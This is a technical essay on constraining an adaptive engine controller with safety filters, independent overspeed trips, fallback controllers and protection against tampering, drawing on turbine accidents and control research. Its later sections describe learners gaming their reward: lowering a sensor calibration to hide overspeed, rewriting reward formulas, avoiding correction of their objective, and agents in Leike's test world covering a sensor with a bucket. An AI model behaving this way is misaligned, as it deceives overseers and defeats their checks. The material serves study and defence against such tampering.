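| True reward (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The added term counted 1 for each rug and 1 for still holding dirt at the end of the episode. Osei calls the method constrained but fixed the multiplier at 2.0 throughout, so in practice it was a penalty. It worked on the rugs, but how much the penalty contributed is less clear, because the second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and Osei describes giving only that robot demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the demonstrations were gradually overwritten, and the robot's true reward then fell back towards the first robot's, even though the penalty was still in place.

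Osei also proves that in this room the gain in proxy reward always equals the true reward plus the cost. A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K in every episode. This is a much stronger guarantee than a penalty can provide, but Osei did not test a hard cap. The check of the formula also conflicts with the reported results in two ways. It lists a cost of 1 for the second robot, which means the robot was left holding dirt, although the text describes its policy as free of that behaviour. It also lists gains of 2 and 3 for the two robots, although both start from the same layout and finish on 23.

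The experiment used one layout, so it shows only that this can work. The cost also covered both tricks available in a room Osei had designed. An engine's designers would have to list every trick in advance, whereas a limit on engine speed applies however the controller exceeds it.

### A filter on the torque command

A safety filter leaves the objective alone. It receives each torque command, checks it against the limit, and passes on the nearest safe one. One common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge. For the engine, h = 1.05 − n. The filter requires that h never shrink too fast for its present size:

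dh/dt ≥ −2h, which is the same as dn/dt ≤ 2(1.05 − n)

The closer the engine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If it always accelerates as fast as the rule permits, the gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) and never quite closes. Substituting the rotor equation, 3 dn/dt = q − l, turns the rule into a cap on torque:

q ≤ l + 6(1.05 − n)

At a load of 0.8, the torque cap is 1.10 when the speed is 1.00, 0.86 when it is 1.04, and 0.80 at the limit of 1.05, where torque balances load and acceleration stops. At a speed of 1.04, the filter passes a command of 0.7 unchanged but reduces a command of 1.0 to 0.86. If the controller always commands full torque, the engine receives it until the speed reaches about 1.017. The filter then reduces the torque so that the speed approaches 1.05 gradually.

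The cap does not depend on the value of output. If that value rises from 100 to 150, the controller will command a higher speed and the filter will trim more, but the speed will still not pass 1.05. The same is true if the controller's gain drifts, if its reward model is wrong or if someone edits V.

This simple cap relies on torque changing instantly. Real actuators have limits, so a filter may command something the machine cannot do. In *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem for a truck that had to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. They used a barrier condition that accounts for the truck's inertia. They then simulated the worst case, with the heaviest truck at top speed on the steepest descent and the vehicle ahead braking as hard as possible, and accepted the filter's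 settings only if the truck still kept the minimum distance.

### Filters that plan a way back

A suitable h is often hard to find for a complicated machine. The predictive filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoids needing one by planning ahead. At every time step, it searches for a short sequence of commands that keeps the machine within its limits and ends in a set of states where a simple controller is known to be safe. Among these sequences, it chooses the one whose first command is closest to the learner's proposed command, and sends only that first command to the machine.

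If the search fails, the filter follows the rest of its last successful plan, which gets one step shorter each time, until it finds a new plan or reaches the safe set. A machine that starts with a valid plan therefore always has one.

That argument holds only if the model is perfect. To allow for error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits progressively along each plan and avoid regions where the model is too uncertain. They prove that for any amount of tightening there is some model error small enough for the filter to keep the machine safe with a chosen probability. In their simulation, a learner had to swing a pendulum from hanging down to pointing up, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, with no violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the learner broke the limits. By the final steps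 of each 20-step plan, the tightening had shrunk the limits by more than a third.

The engine has an easy safe state, with the valve shut and the load slowing the rotor. Suppose the valve takes 0.2 seconds to close, and torque falls steadily from 0.8 to zero in that time. If the load vanishes just as the valve starts to close, the rotor's speed rises by 0.8 × 0.2 / (2 × 3), or about 0.027, before the torque is gone. If the engineers require every plan to survive a loss of load, the filter will hold the engine at about 1.023. The simple cap would let it run at 1.05 and overshoot to 1.077.

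### What filtering costs

As many engineers expect, a filter does reduce performance in one sense, because it forbids speeds that V rewards. But the fair comparison is with the best controller that also respects the limit. On the engine, that controller runs at 1.05 and scores 81.8. With the simple cap, the engine also reaches 1.05, about a second later. Holding the speed at 1.023 because of the slow valve scores 80.9, about 1 per cent less.

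*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves a general version of this. If a filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, a policy trained optimally behind the filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy. This is because the filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best one is still available, and its output is always safe, so no filtered policy can do better than that.

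The result requires a filter that is perfect in the sense just given, and the same filter must stay in place after training. Training must start from states where safety is still possible, rewards must be bounded, and neither the machine's behaviour nor its rewards may change over time. If an engine wears and its output sells at changing prices, this last condition fails, so the controller may need retraining to earn as much as possible. Price changes do not affect the safety part of the argument, because the filter does not use prices, but wear does if it makes the filter's model wrong.

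Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks. A filter that simulated each action followed by a stop allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another filter, which needed less computation because it relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, though fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Final performance with the filters was as good as or better than with the unfiltered methods.

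Other trials agree that the cost is small, though most of their evidence comes from simulations of fairly simple tasks.

- **Truck.** On a simulated motorway, Hailemichael and colleagues' filtered learner averaged 9.30 miles per gallon. A learner that had only penalties for getting too close or crashing averaged 9.31, and a conventional controller 8.6. In town the figures were 7.35, 7.38 and 6.8. Once trained, the penalised learner was just as good, but it had to make unsafe moves to learn. The filtered one never came too close, even in training.
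- **Half-Cheetah.** Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, required its average forward speed to stay below 2. Their filter allowed no violations over 100 episodes, at the price of slightly lower returns than an unconstrained learner and one with a multiplier. The limit applied to a running average, so single strides could be faster.
- **Drone.** Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues filtered the drone's commands during training, penalised it in proportion to the filter's corrections, and started each episode from a safe state. Violations fell to 0.22 per cent of training steps, and the few that remained came from a deliberate softening of the limits.

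Filtering only after training was less successful. The drone's original controller kept steering towards the limits and the filter kept correcting it, which made the commands jerky. Training with the filter more than halved this jerkiness. It made each training step about five times slower, but the drone needed far fewer steps. In flights of a real drone, the controllers trained this way tracked the path up to 20 per cent better than one trained with neither filter nor penalty.

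### When the filter is wrong, too cautious or missing

A filter depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model. If the engine's speed sensor reads 0.02 low, the filter will let the true speed reach 1.07. If the load estimate is 0.06 too high, the engine will settle at 1.06, because under the cap the error in speed is a sixth of the error in load. Delay is worse. If the load disconnects at a speed of 1.04 while torque is 0.86, and the signal takes 0.1 seconds to reach the filter, the speed will be about 1.069 by the time it arrives.

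Designers can allow for these errors by calculating them and lowering the filter's limit to match. With a speed error of up to 0.005 and a load error of up to 0.03, a filter set to 1.04 will keep the true speed below 1.05 in steady running, and the engine loses only 0.3 in value. The delay needs its own margin or a faster signal, such as a contact on the load's circuit breaker. No margin covers a sensor that fails completely, so the trip at 1.10 needs its own hardware.

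A margin can also be too large. An engineer who distrusts the load signal might ignore it and assume the worst case, a load of zero. The cap becomes q ≤ 6(1.05 − n), and with a true load of 0.8 the engine cannot get above 0.917. Its value falls to 76.3. This is safe, but operators who lose money every hour because of a filter will look for ways to switch it off. Curi and colleagues treat the degree of caution as a tuning parameter. Anyone who tunes it should do so openly and show the error calculations, since loosening it can relax the limit as quietly as lowering λ.

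The objection with the most striking evidence is that a learner may come to rely on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their drone controllers with the filter and then without it. The highest possible return was 250.

| How the controller was trained | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
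| Filter, correction penalty of weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 10 | 211 | 211 |

The returns with the filter are too close together, given how much they vary between runs, to rank these methods, but the 31 is clearly different. That controller had learned to fly a drone with a filter attached and could barely fly one without it. A heavier penalty on corrections eliminated the loss of performance, but every controller in the experiment still broke the limits once the filter was removed.

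An engine controller could learn the same behaviour and command full torque all day because the filter keeps the speed down. If a technician then bypasses the filter at a load of 0.8, the engine accelerates from 1.05 to 1.10 in 0.75 seconds. The engineers should therefore approve the controller and the filter as a pair, and have the engine switch to a simple governor whenever the filter is off. They should also log every correction the filter makes, because corrections that become more frequent each month are an early sign that the controller's objective, its settings or the engine itself has changed.

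Penalising the controller for the filter's corrections is a good use of a penalty term, because the controller learns to stay clear of the limit while the filter enforces it. The same design can use constraints to handle the yearly budgets. The 1.05 limit itself belongs in the filter, where a rise in the price of output cannot push the speed above it.

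## Building a limit and a shutdown that the controller cannot adjust

A safety filter holds the engine at 1.05 only while its sensors, model and processor all work, so the engine needs backup protection. A backup layer helps only if it still works after the fault that disabled the layers before it.

| Layer | What it does on the engine | What it must not share with the layers before it |
|---|---|---|
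| Adaptive controller | Chooses the speed and commands torque | – |
| Limit logic | Caps torque to keep speed at or below 1.05 | Memory that the controller can write to, or speed and load readings that the controller has processed |
| Fallback controller | Holds rated speed with a fixed gain when the adaptive controller misbehaves | Learned settings, adaptive code, or the processor that runs them |
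| Independent trip | Shuts off the steam at 1.10 | Sensors, processor, software, power supply, steam valve, or any remote access to its settings |

A single fault in any part that the controller and the limit share can affect both. If the limit logic uses a speed reading that the controller has scaled wrongly, neither will detect an overspeed. If both run on one processor, a frozen program stops both. A fallback that uses the adaptive controller's gain is also affected by any drift in that gain. If the limit is stored where the controller can write, one bad update can change it.

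*Turbine Overspeed Systems and Required Response Times* (Taylor and Smith, 2009) describes a turbine that drove a boiler's feed pump and had an overspeed limit in its governor's software. The turbine's working range ended at about 8,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), but the governor's scale ran to 10,000. The limit was set at 105 per cent of the scale, or 10,500 rpm, which made it useless. When another pump stopped and demand on this one rose, the turbine sped up until it was shut down by a mechanical trip, which worked because it did not use the governor's scale.

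### From a spring-loaded bolt to three speed circuits

The traditional trip is a small weight, or bolt, that a spring holds inside the turbine shaft. At the trip speed the spring can no longer hold it, so the bolt moves outwards and strikes a lever. The lever drains the oil that holds the steam stop valves open, so springs and the flow of steam push them shut. The governor controls speed with a separate set of valves. The bolt needs no electricity or software, so nothing a controller learns or calculates can affect it.

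It is also imprecise. EPRI's *Turbine Overspeed Trip Modernization* (2006), a guide from the American power industry's research institute, puts the variation in trip speed at up to 50 rpm either way, or nearly 3 per cent on a turbine rated at 1,800 rpm. On the example engine, a bolt set to 1.10 might act between about 1.07 and 1.13. Bolts can also stick without outward sign, and the only full test is to overspeed the turbine on purpose. Insurers told EPRI that half of all catastrophic overspeeds at power plants had happened during such tests.

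Modern trips are electronic. Probes beside a toothed wheel on the shaft produce a pulse as each tooth passes, and a logic unit converts the pulses to a speed and compares it with the setting. Two standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API) govern much of the practice. API 612 covers special-purpose steam turbines, and Taylor and Smith quote its requirement for three independent measuring circuits, any two of which can trip the turbine. API 670 covers machinery protection systems. According to a summary by the supplier Istec, *What does the API Standard 670 state about overspeed detection systems?*, the overspeed system must have no other function and must share no components with other monitoring or protection systems.

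Most published guidance predates the current editions of both standards. The current API 612 is *Petroleum, Petrochemical, and Natural Gas Industries* (2020), which API corrected in 2025 and reconfirmed in January 2026. The current API 670 is *Machinery Protection Systems* (2025). Some figures quoted below come from older editions, so a designer should take every figure from the current ones.

A common objection to independent trips is that they will stop the engine for no reason. The two-out-of-three rule addresses this. Suppose that over some period each circuit has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real overspeed and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm.

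| Arrangement | Chance of missing an overspeed | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit | 1% | 1% |
| Two circuits, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two circuits, both needed | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three circuits, any two can trip | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three circuits improve both figures only if they fail independently. If one miss in ten comes from a cause that disables all three circuits at once, the chance of missing an overspeed rises from 0.03 to about 0.12 per cent. Most of that comes from the shared cause, and a fourth circuit would not reduce that part.

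Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Three units running identical software contain the same programming errors, and EPRI accepts that careful development can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. The governor's probes and the trip's probes often read the same toothed wheel. Taylor and Smith describe another feed-pump turbine whose overspeed device began to miss pulses above 6,200 rpm, possibly because the rotor shifted slightly at high speed. The device failed to trip at 8,000 rpm in two successive annual tests.

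Keeping the old bolt would guard against a software error common to all three circuits. EPRI still favours removing it, because testing it is dangerous, and suggests that owners consider keeping an older electronic trip as a second system of a different design. A second electronic trip also seems the better choice for the example engine. If it comes from another maker and has different software and its own wheel, it gives most of the bolt's protection and can be tested without overspeeding the engine.

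The trip's power supply needs the same attention. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* describes a failure at the Crystal River 3 power station. A defective spring and a corroded fuse holder that lowered the voltage to a solenoid valve prevented the turbine from tripping. Operators could not trip it by hand either, so they disconnected the generator and let the turbine speed up until it tripped on overspeed. EPRI instead recommends circuits that need power to keep the turbine running, so that a loss of power trips it. This arrangement needs a reliable supply, because any power cut will stop the turbine.

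The controller also must not be able to open the trip's valve. NRC (1994) reports that during a refuelling shutdown at one plant, a failed relay let the turbine control system's speed circuit jump from 0 to 1,800 rpm on its own, which opened the main stop valves. Valves further upstream closed and prevented an overspeed. On the example engine, the trip should be able to send its readings to the controller, but no signal from the controller should reach the trip or its valve. EPRI likewise advises that the trip protect its settings from any remote system connected to it.

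### Three backups that stuck together

Redundant backups give little protection when they share a weakness, as the destruction of a turbine at the Salem 2 nuclear plant in New Jersey on 9 November 1991 shows. Ornstein's *Operating Experience Feedback Report*, a 1995 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reconstructs the events.

The plant was at full power, and an operator was testing the turbine's mechanical protection. To prevent the test from stopping the plant, the operator held a lever that disabled the mechanical overspeed trip and 12 other trip signals. Three solenoid valves remained as backup. A 1.5-second drop in oil pressure then shut down the reactor and started to close the steam valves. One of the solenoids should have kept the steam valves closed, but it did not move, so the steam valves reopened when the pressure recovered. The generator disconnected from the grid after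 30 seconds, as designed, which left the turbine with steam and no load. The other two solenoids should have cut off the steam at 103 per cent of rated speed, but they did not move either.

The turbine reached about 2,900 rpm, about 60 per cent above its rated 1,800. Blades broke through a steel casing more than 3 centimetres thick, escaping hydrogen exploded, and oil caught fire. The only injury was one case of smoke inhalation. The plant was out of service for six months, and repairs cost an estimated 100 million to 600 million dollars.

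All three solenoids had jammed mechanically. The plant had no preventive maintenance for them, and it tested two of them as a pair, so a test could not reveal that only one had failed. Three weeks earlier, both had failed that test. Staff started the turbine anyway because they did not believe both could fail at once and concluded that the test procedure was faulty.

The turbine's manufacturer had estimated the chance of an accident that threw out fragments at between one in a million and one in ten million per turbine per year. Ornstein's estimate from operating experience, based on this single accident, is about one in a thousand. One accident cannot give a precise rate, but the manufacturer's calculation had assumed maintenance and testing that the plant did not carry out. Certified failure rates for modern trips depend on similar assumptions. Under the international scheme that EPRI recommends,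 a trip certified to safety integrity level 3 should have at most one dangerous failure in about 1,100 years, but that figure does not apply if the owner never checks the valves.

A similar accident happened before Salem, in 1956, when a turbine at Uskmouth in Wales reached 170 per cent of its rated speed and burst. By one account, water had contaminated the oil that the control valves and the emergency trip valves shared, and the sludge jammed both sets. By another, deposits on the steam valves caused the failure.

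### Counting the milliseconds

An engine that trips at 1.10 still goes above 1.10, because steam continues to flow until the valve has closed. At full torque with no load, the engine gains a third of its rated speed every second. The table adds up the delays for two versions of the trip system, which differ only in the solenoid's wiring and the length of an oil pipe.

| Delay | As built | After a refit |
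|---|---|---|
| Detecting the overspeed | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Solenoid valve | 140 ms | 220 ms |
| Oil line | 30 ms | 100 ms |
| Steam valve closing | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 410 ms | 560 ms |
| Peak speed | 1.10 + 0.41/3 = 1.24 | 1.10 + 0.56/3 = 1.29 |

The steam valve's time is illustrative, but the other figures come from Taylor and Smith. The 2000 edition of API 670 sets a limit of 40 ms for detection, with a warning that this might be too slow for some machines. The solenoid times come from a test on a real trip system, with and without a diode across the coil. Technicians often add such diodes to stop sparks from wearing out relay contacts. The diode makes the coil's current die away slowly, so the valve takes longer to move after the power goes off. A metal oxide varistor also suppresses the spark, and gave times of 142 to 147 ms. The oil-line figures come from a system in which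 engineers shortened a pipe from 20 feet to 2 feet.

The two changes to the refitted engine have raised the peak stress in the rotor from 53 to 66 per cent above its rated value, though neither looks like a change to the safety limit. The setting is still 1.10, and a test that raises the speed slowly would show the trip acting at 1.10, as before.

Whether these peaks are acceptable depends on how the turbine loses its load. The 2005 edition of API 612, as Taylor and Smith quote it, allowed up to 127 per cent of rated speed if the turbine suddenly lost the rotating mass coupled to it, as when a coupling breaks. If the load vanished but the driven machine stayed attached, the maximum was 120 per cent unless the buyer specified otherwise. Both the original and the refitted engine exceed 120 per cent, and only the original stays within 127 per cent.

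The sum leaves out several things, which do not all push the same way:

- **Steam during closure.** It assumes full flow until the steam valve has shut. Taylor and Smith's examples count about half, which would lower the two peaks to 1.20 and 1.25.
- **Steam already past the valve.** This steam goes on expanding and driving the rotor. If it delivers as much as a tenth of a second at full torque, it exactly cancels the previous reduction.
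- **A lighter rotor.** If a broken coupling removes a third of the rotating mass, the engine's time constant falls from 3 seconds to 2. Even the system as built would then peak at about 1.30.

The effect of trapped steam varies greatly between machines. *Large Steam Turbine Overspeed Trip Mitigation in Large Olefins Plans* calls trapped steam the largest contributor to steam-turbine overspeed. In Taylor and Smith's examples, it supplies about 5 per cent of the energy added after the trip in a 22-megawatt turbine, but more than half in a 224-megawatt one with long steam paths. API 612 requires a calculation that adds up all these energies. *Steam Turbine Overspeed Scenarios* (Bucciarelli, Checcacci and colleagues, 2021) compares that method with a more accurate dynamic model of a sudden coupling failure, and warns that overspeed can become a primary design constraint when the rotor is light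 relative to the turbine's power.

If the peak is too high, the simplest remedy is to remove delay. Lowering the setting also works, but it brings the trip closer to normal running. Another option is to measure acceleration, because, as Turbomachinery Magazine's *Advances in turbine overspeed safety systems* points out, a trip based on speed alone ignores how fast the rotor is accelerating when it reaches the setting. To keep the engine as built below 1.20 after a full loss of load, the trip would have to act at about 1.06. If it also measured acceleration, it could act that early only when acceleration was high, and at 1.10 otherwise. Measuring acceleration makes the trip more sensitive to noise, however, because uneven spacing between the wheel's teeth can look like acceleration.

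### A fallback that is already running

A trip stops production, and it doesn't act when a controller runs the engine badly at a safe speed. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Overspeed Protection System Design, Verification and Testing* (2014) treats the ordinary control system as the first line of defence and argues that a good one should handle a sudden loss of load without a trip. An adaptive controller may not be able to do that, so the engine also has a fallback controller, a simple governor with a fixed gain.

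Control engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. A monitor watches a complex controller that nobody can fully verify in advance and switches to a simple, verified one when something goes wrong. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, partly to upgrade control software safely while a plant was running. Sha summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

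The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still recover. Suppose that on the engine the handover takes 0.05 seconds, and the governor's valve then takes 0.2 seconds to close, with torque falling steadily. If the load has gone, the speed will rise by a further 0.15 times the acceleration at the moment of the decision. The monitor can therefore hand over as soon as

n + 0.15 dn/dt ≥ 1.09

At a steady speed of 1.05, the acceleration is zero and the adaptive controller keeps running the engine. After a full loss of load at full torque, the acceleration is 0.33 per second, so the monitor switches away from the adaptive controller at 1.04. The speed peaks at 1.09, and the engine doesn't trip. A monitor that waited for the speed itself to reach 1.09 would act too late, because the speed would then rise towards 1.14.

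### The NASA turbofan study

In *Runtime Assurance Protection for Advanced Turbofan Engine Control*, Schierman, Neal and colleagues applied this approach to a detailed NASA simulation of an airliner's engine, using a design they traced to Simplex. They call software trusted if engineers can verify it to certification standards before it operates, and untrusted if it is too complex for that. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all be trusted because they have to work when the untrusted software fails.

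The untrusted controller in the study estimated the engine's thrust, which no sensor can measure directly, and tuned its estimate as the engine aged. The fallback was a conventional controller that regulated the ratio of the engine's outlet pressure to its inlet pressure. Both controlled the engine by requesting a rate of fuel flow.

Whichever controller was in charge, its request passed through engine protection logic of a kind that airliners already use. For each upper limit, such as fan speed, exhaust temperature or core acceleration, this logic calculates the most fuel the engine can take without crossing it. It selects the lowest of these figures and the controller's request, then raises the result if necessary to the minimum that keeps the flame alight. The researchers kept this logic active at all times and made it responsible for safety, while the new monitor judged whether the untrusted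 controller was performing properly.

Each simulation moved the throttle from idle to take-off power between 5 and 15 seconds. With no fault, the untrusted controller reached 90 per cent of its final thrust at about 10 seconds, and the fallback reached that level at 17. The researchers then introduced three faults.

| Fault in the untrusted controller | Protection logic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden large increases in the fuel request | Blocked them | Engine ran almost normally |
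| Fuel request falling steadily from 15 seconds | Stopped intervening | Monitor switched to the fallback at about 24 seconds, and thrust recovered |
| Sluggish response to the throttle | Did not intervene | Monitor switched at 15 seconds, and thrust recovered |

The protection logic prevented the sudden increases from causing a surge, a violent breakdown of the compressor's airflow, and shutting the engine down. The engine behaved so normally that nobody would have noticed the fault unless the monitor also checked the fuel requests. On the example engine, the log of filter corrections would likewise reveal faults that the filter hides.

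The other two faults were harder to catch because the engine lost thrust while staying within every limit, so a safety filter would not have intervened. The monitor instead compared the engine's pressure ratio with the ratio the fallback would have achieved. For the falling fuel request, it switched to the fallback when the engine's ratio dropped below 90 per cent of that figure. A threshold of 98 or 99 per cent would have triggered the switch sooner, but noise and differences between engines could then have caused false switches.

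Both switches were smooth, which Schierman and colleagues attribute to running the fallback in "shadow mode", where it calculates a command at every step even while the other controller is operating the machine. Many controllers keep a running total of past error, and a controller that was not already running may start with the wrong total and jolt the machine.

The results support the arrangement, but they come from one simulated engine with working sensors and valves. The researchers chose the faults themselves, and they were still developing a general method for deciding when to switch. They did not measure how often the monitor would switch without cause. Even with no fault, the untrusted controller briefly took the compressor below the 11 per cent surge margin that the researchers had set as the limit, despite the protection logic.

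### Limits that are too cautious

On NASA's simulated engine, the protection logic reduced performance more than necessary. The part that limits core acceleration held the engine well below its permitted acceleration during rapid increases in power. The limit itself was reasonable, but the logic had poorly tuned gains and followed it badly.

Schierman and colleagues retuned those gains with a method that needs no model of the engine. Each round uses two simulated runs. The first records how far the engine's acceleration departs from the permitted curve, and the second feeds that error back as the input to show how changing each gain would affect the error. Their measure of squared error had fallen by 45 per cent after 25 rounds, but after 100 it was slightly higher than after 25. The best gains varied by no more than 15 per cent across the altitudes and speeds they tested, so a single set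 might suit all of them.

The example engine's designers can follow the same order, looking for unneeded margin in the tuning of the limit logic before anyone proposes a higher limit. They should tune the logic in simulation and install the results as fixed values, because limit logic that tuned itself in service would need its own limit.

### When stopping is dangerous or no sensor measures the harm

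Unlike the example engine, an aircraft engine cannot be safely stopped in flight, and a loss of expected thrust may be as dangerous to the pilot as a surge. The protection logic in the NASA study therefore sets a minimum fuel flow as well as a maximum, and the last resort is a fallback that can "recover and return to base". This fallback has to be better than a governor that only needs to work until the engine stops, because it must handle every condition in which the adaptive controller might fail, for as long as the flight lasts.

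Shutting down an engine on the ground can also create a hazard. If the example engine drives a pump that cools a chemical reactor, a trip protects the rotor but endangers the reactor. Removing the trip would not help, because a burst rotor would also stop the pump. The owner needs a second pump with a separate drive, and the trip should start it automatically.

The layers also work only if someone can define the danger as a number and measure it. Schierman and colleagues regard turbofans as a favourable case, because a short list of speeds, temperatures and pressures describes nearly everything that can go wrong. They expect run-time assurance to be much harder for systems with a safe region of many dimensions or a complicated definition of safety.

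Even the example engine can suffer harm that no single sensor shows. Metal fatigue builds up over thousands of changes in speed and temperature, and every reading can be normal on the day a crack starts. For slow problems like this, Schierman and colleagues suggest statistical checks on a moving window of past data, with further analysis during maintenance. An estimate of remaining fatigue life could trigger the fallback or an inspection, but it is too uncertain to operate a trip. Where no estimate is possible, it is safer to remove the controller's means of doing the harm, as the tokamak researchers did with the coils.

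## Protecting the objective and the sensors from tampering

The filter, the fallback controller and the trip all depend on stored numbers and sensor readings, so a false value can defeat them even when every part works. Tampering means altering the objective, the measurements or the limits instead of running the engine better. Outsiders, insiders with legitimate access and the optimiser itself can all do it.

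| | Stored objective | Measurements | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Changes the 20 in V to 10 | Sends the controller a false speed | Reprograms the trip |
| Insider | Understates running cost to justify more output | Recalibrates a sensor to silence an alarm | Raises 1.05 to meet a delivery date |
| Optimiser | Overwrites a coefficient it can reach | Shifts a sensor's calibration | Disables a shutdown that lowers its score |

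Outsiders and insiders usually know what they are doing. An optimiser can tamper without any idea that it is doing so.

### A speed sensor within the controller's reach

Suppose the designers calculate V from the engine's output and fuel meters, then subtract 1,000 times the amount by which the speed reading exceeds 1.05. At a shaft speed of 1.29, the penalty is about 241. Slowing the shaft to 1.05 removes the penalty, and so does a sensor that reads 0.24 low. The false reading gives a higher total, 86.1 instead of 81.8, because the engine keeps the extra output.

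Suppose the controller can correct the sensor for ageing by adjusting a calibration factor c, so that the reading is c times the true speed. If c falls from 1 to 0.99, the shaft can run at 1.061 while the reading stays at 1.05, and the score rises from 81.8 to 82.2. An optimiser that varies both c and the speed will keep lowering c and raising the speed until c is about 0.81 and the shaft is at 1.29, because c is just another setting that affects the score. A safety filter that uses the same reading will not intervene.

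A second sensor reveals the problem, provided the controller cannot influence it. If each sensor is accurate to within 0.005, two working sensors never differ by more than 0.01, and an alarm set at that difference will sound as the shaft passes 1.06. With only two sensors, a technician has to find out which one is wrong, and the filter should use the higher reading until then. With a third sensor, two-out-of-three voting can identify the faulty one. The alarm should go to people and not affect the controller's score, because a controller that learned from it could keep the shaft just below 1.06, where the alarm does not sound.

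Other measurements can help. *Evil Bubbles* (Krotofil, 2017) points out that the laws of physics link the states of all of a machine's components, so a false reading tends to conflict with the true ones. If the engine's shaft speed rises from 1.05 to 1.29 while the speed reading stays the same, the fuel bill rises by 86 per cent, which is easy to notice. If the shaft speed rises only to 1.06, the bill rises by 3 per cent, which wear or poor fuel might also explain. The fuel meter is therefore a useful check on large errors but cannot replace the second speed sensor.

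### When tampering raises the score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a learner can tamper. In reward function tampering, it changes the program that calculates its reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In input tampering, it changes the information the program receives, as in the calibration example. The boat that circled to hit the same blocks did neither, because it exploited a bad formula without changing the formula or its inputs.

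They analyse both with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. It can therefore have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The engine could have three such paths:

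- command → shaft speed → speed reading → score
- command → stored formula → score
- command → sensor calibration → speed reading → score

The owner wants the controller to use only the first path. If the controller cannot write to the stored formula or the calibration, the other two paths lose their first arrow and the incentive to tamper disappears, however capable the controller is. The diagram can prove only that an incentive is absent. An arrow means that one thing may affect another, so a complete path is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the controller will tamper.

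The analysis also shows a drawback of separate sensors. If the controller steers by the same reading that determines its score, falsifying that reading impairs its control, but it can falsify a sensor used only for scoring without steering any worse. Such a sensor therefore needs especially good protection.

### Judging plans by the present objective

For reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. A standard learner chooses its actions to maximise

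Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the machine at time t and Θₜ is the reward formula stored at that time. The learner can raise this sum by changing the formula. The remedy is to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where k is the moment of decision. The agent now judges every future state by the formula it has at present, so a more generous formula later earns it nothing.

In one example, an agent on a small grid should collect diamonds, but its stored reward formula mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the formula. Stepping on one tile switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1, and stepping on another does the same for diamonds.

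| Agent | Effect on the formula | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by the present formula and foresees that a new one would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Judges by the present formula and plans as if it will always follow it | Leaves the tiles alone and accepts correction | Diamonds |

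These are deductions about ideal agents that nobody trained. The agent that collects only rocks is the "realistic" one from the earlier discussion of self-modification. The agent that collects diamonds is more useful to an engine's owner because it would not resist a correction to V. But it would not guard V against an accidental change either, so the owner still has to protect the stored copy of V.

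The guarantee for that agent assumes that the formula scores the state of the machine, not the formula itself, and that the formula affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption could easily fail in a plant. For example, a scheduling program might read the running-cost coefficient in V and let engines with a lower coefficient run faster. By lowering the coefficient from 20 to 10, the controller could then get permission for a speed that its current formula already favours.

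The remedy does not prevent input tampering, because the present formula also gives a good score for a false reading. One answer is to score the agent's estimate of the machine's state instead. A controller that accounts for the fall in c to 0.81 would estimate the shaft speed at 1.29 and incur the full penalty, although the reading is 1.05. This works only if the scoring program interprets the estimate correctly and the sensors sometimes reveal the true state. Neither remedy corrects an objective that was wrong from the start. Everitt and colleagues left the task of turning both remedies into practical algorithms to later work.

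The feedback used to train a learned objective can also distort it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how preference training can reinforce unwanted behaviour in language models, such as promoting a brand, when that behaviour tends to accompany good answers. The model does not have to detect that it is being trained for this to happen. An engine's reward model could acquire a similar bias if operators judge only runs that the controller produced. If the controller's smoothest runs are also its fastest, operators who prefer smooth running will teach the reward model to favour speed. Adding some smooth, slow runs from the fallback controller would help to separate smoothness from speed.

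### Experiments on buckets and off-switches

In 2017, Leike and colleagues included a sensor task among their small test worlds. The agent earned reward for every tomato plant that looked watered, and each watered plant had a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. Stepping onto one cell put a bucket over the agent's head, which made all the plants look watered. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

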